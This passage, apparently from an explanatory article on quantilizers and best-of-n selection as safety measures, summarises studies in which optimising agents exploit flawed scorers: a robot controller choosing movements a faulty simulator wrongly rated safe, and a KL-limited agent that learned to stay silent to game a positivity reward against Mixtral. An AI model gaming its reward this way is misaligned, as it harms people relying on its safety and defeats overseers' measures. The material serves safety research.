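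Yu and colleagues also describe an earlier method by Huang and colleagues (2025), which keeps the distribution of chosen answers close to the base distribution by limiting the chi-squared divergence between them. This divergence carries the same information as the Rényi divergence of order 2. With this method, quality provably doesn't fall as n grows, but in practice it seldom beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Yu and colleagues consider it too conservative because it penalizes unusual answers equally, whether or not their scores are wrong.

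### Robots choosing between movements

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-n on a simulated robot arm and measured safety directly. The arm handled objects while avoiding obstacles and simulated human hands. At each decision, the controller proposed up to 75 short movements, and a simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers then introduced errors into the simulator's predictions by adding noise to the positions of objects or by making the arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

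| Selection | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (n = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, faulty simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |

With a faulty simulator, selection still helped slightly across all 60 tasks but lost most of its safety benefit. In some groups of tasks, more candidates made the results worse. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, violations in the hardest human-safety tasks rose from 10% of runs at n = 30 to 18% at n = 75. These groups were singled out because they showed the effect, and each percentage comes from only 50 runs.

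Khattar and colleagues also counted how often the program chose an unsafe movement that the simulator had predicted to be safe. For the simulator with noisy positions, they used one set of saved decisions and varied n, the number of candidates the program could consider. The program made 95 such choices at n = 5 and 161 at n = 75, even under a rule that excluded every movement with a predicted violation.

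These counts give a rough upper limit on how much of the bound the program used. The expected number of unsafe choices at n = 5 is at most five times the number without selection. If the 95 observed is close to that expected number, the bound at n = 5 is at least 95, and the bound at n = 75 is 15 times that, or at least 1,425. The 161 unsafe choices at n = 75 are then at most about 11% of the bound, though they are about 70% more than the program made with five candidates.

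The ceiling applies to a single decision, not a whole run. The robot chose a new movement every five steps, up to 40 times per run, so the multiplier for a particular sequence of movements could be as high as 75^40.

The researchers also tried soft selection at n = 75. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, the best setting lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2% of runs and raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. The improvements were similar when the arm responded too strongly and smaller with noisy positions. These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of soft selection, because they use the best of four settings for each type of error. With 600 runs per setting, a difference of four points could be due to chance.

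### When the base distribution is itself a model

In most practical systems, the base distribution is a model trained to imitate people. The quantilizer's expected harm is then at most 1/q times the model's, which may be higher than people's. If people cause an accident with probability p, and the model's probability of causing it is within ε of that, the quantilizer's probability is at most (p + ε)/q. With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the quantilizer could have up to a 10% chance of causing an accident that people never cause.

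The usual way to train an imitator does little to prevent this, because it penalizes the model heavily for giving low probability to things people do but only lightly for giving some probability to things they never do. For instance, if an otherwise perfect model gives a 1% probability to a disastrous action that no person would take, the KL divergence of people's behavior from the model is only 0.01 nats, while the divergence in the other direction is infinite. Cohen and colleagues use the same asymmetry to show that an agent can stay very close to a model that is very close to people, and still be infinitely far from people.

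They also tested this with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral was also the base distribution, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once both sides had fallen silent, Mixtral predicted more silence, so the agent used most of its budget on the first few replies and almost none after that.

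A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep answering a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations, so they conclude that the agent was probably much further from people than from Mixtral. When another language model compared the conversations, it rated Mixtral's own above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. The experiment limited KL divergence rather than using a quantilizer, but a quantilizer with Mixtral as its base distribution would have the same weakness if silence was among its top-scoring options.

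The imitator that asks for help is designed to remove this error. It keeps a set of models that are plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If the set contains the true model of people's behavior, the imitator never makes an action more likely than people do. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. A quantilizer that multiplied the lowest probabilities by at most 1/q would keep the original harm allowance, apart from any harm caused by asking. The requests become rare in the long run. For now, a set of trained networks would have to stand in for the plausible models. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the set covers all the important possibilities.

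### Ways to train a quantilizer

There is no settled way to train a quantilizer. Everitt and colleagues list as an open question how to make quantilizers efficient while keeping their guarantees. The two obvious approaches differ in how they handle the imitator's errors.

One approach is to train an imitator on all the demonstrations, draw many plans from it and select among the best. This lets the agent use plans that nobody demonstrated, but selection can multiply the imitator's error by 1/q. The other approach, which Carey used, is to select the best demonstrations first and then imitate those. The imitator's error is then added to the chance of an accident without being multiplied, so the limit is p/q plus that error. But the imitator learns from only a fraction q of the data. If its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, an error of ε with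 all the data becomes ε/√q. At q = 0.01, the error would add at most 10ε to the chance of an accident in the second approach, compared with 100ε in the first.

The second approach has a problem with long tasks, because a network that chooses each action from the current situation can begin as one demonstrator did and continue as another did. In a driving task, some people might speed up early and brake late, while others start slowly and brake early. If the network's input doesn't include how the drive began, it might combine the first group's fast start with the second group's approach to the bend. The network could produce that combination much more than 1/q times as often as people do, even if each action is close to what a good demonstrator did.

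Whichever approach designers use, they can check the result by comparing how often the trained agent and people choose plans of a recognizable kind. If the agent chooses one kind more than 1/q times as often as people do, it exceeds the probability cap and isn't a q-quantilizer. In the grid with one goal tile, this check would have revealed the problem at the two higher thresholds, where the agent should have been on the faulty tile in about half of its runs but was there in more than 80%. The check works only for plans common enough to turn up in a test. A harmful plan that the agent chooses once in 10,000 runs would probably not appear in a test of 1,000 runs.
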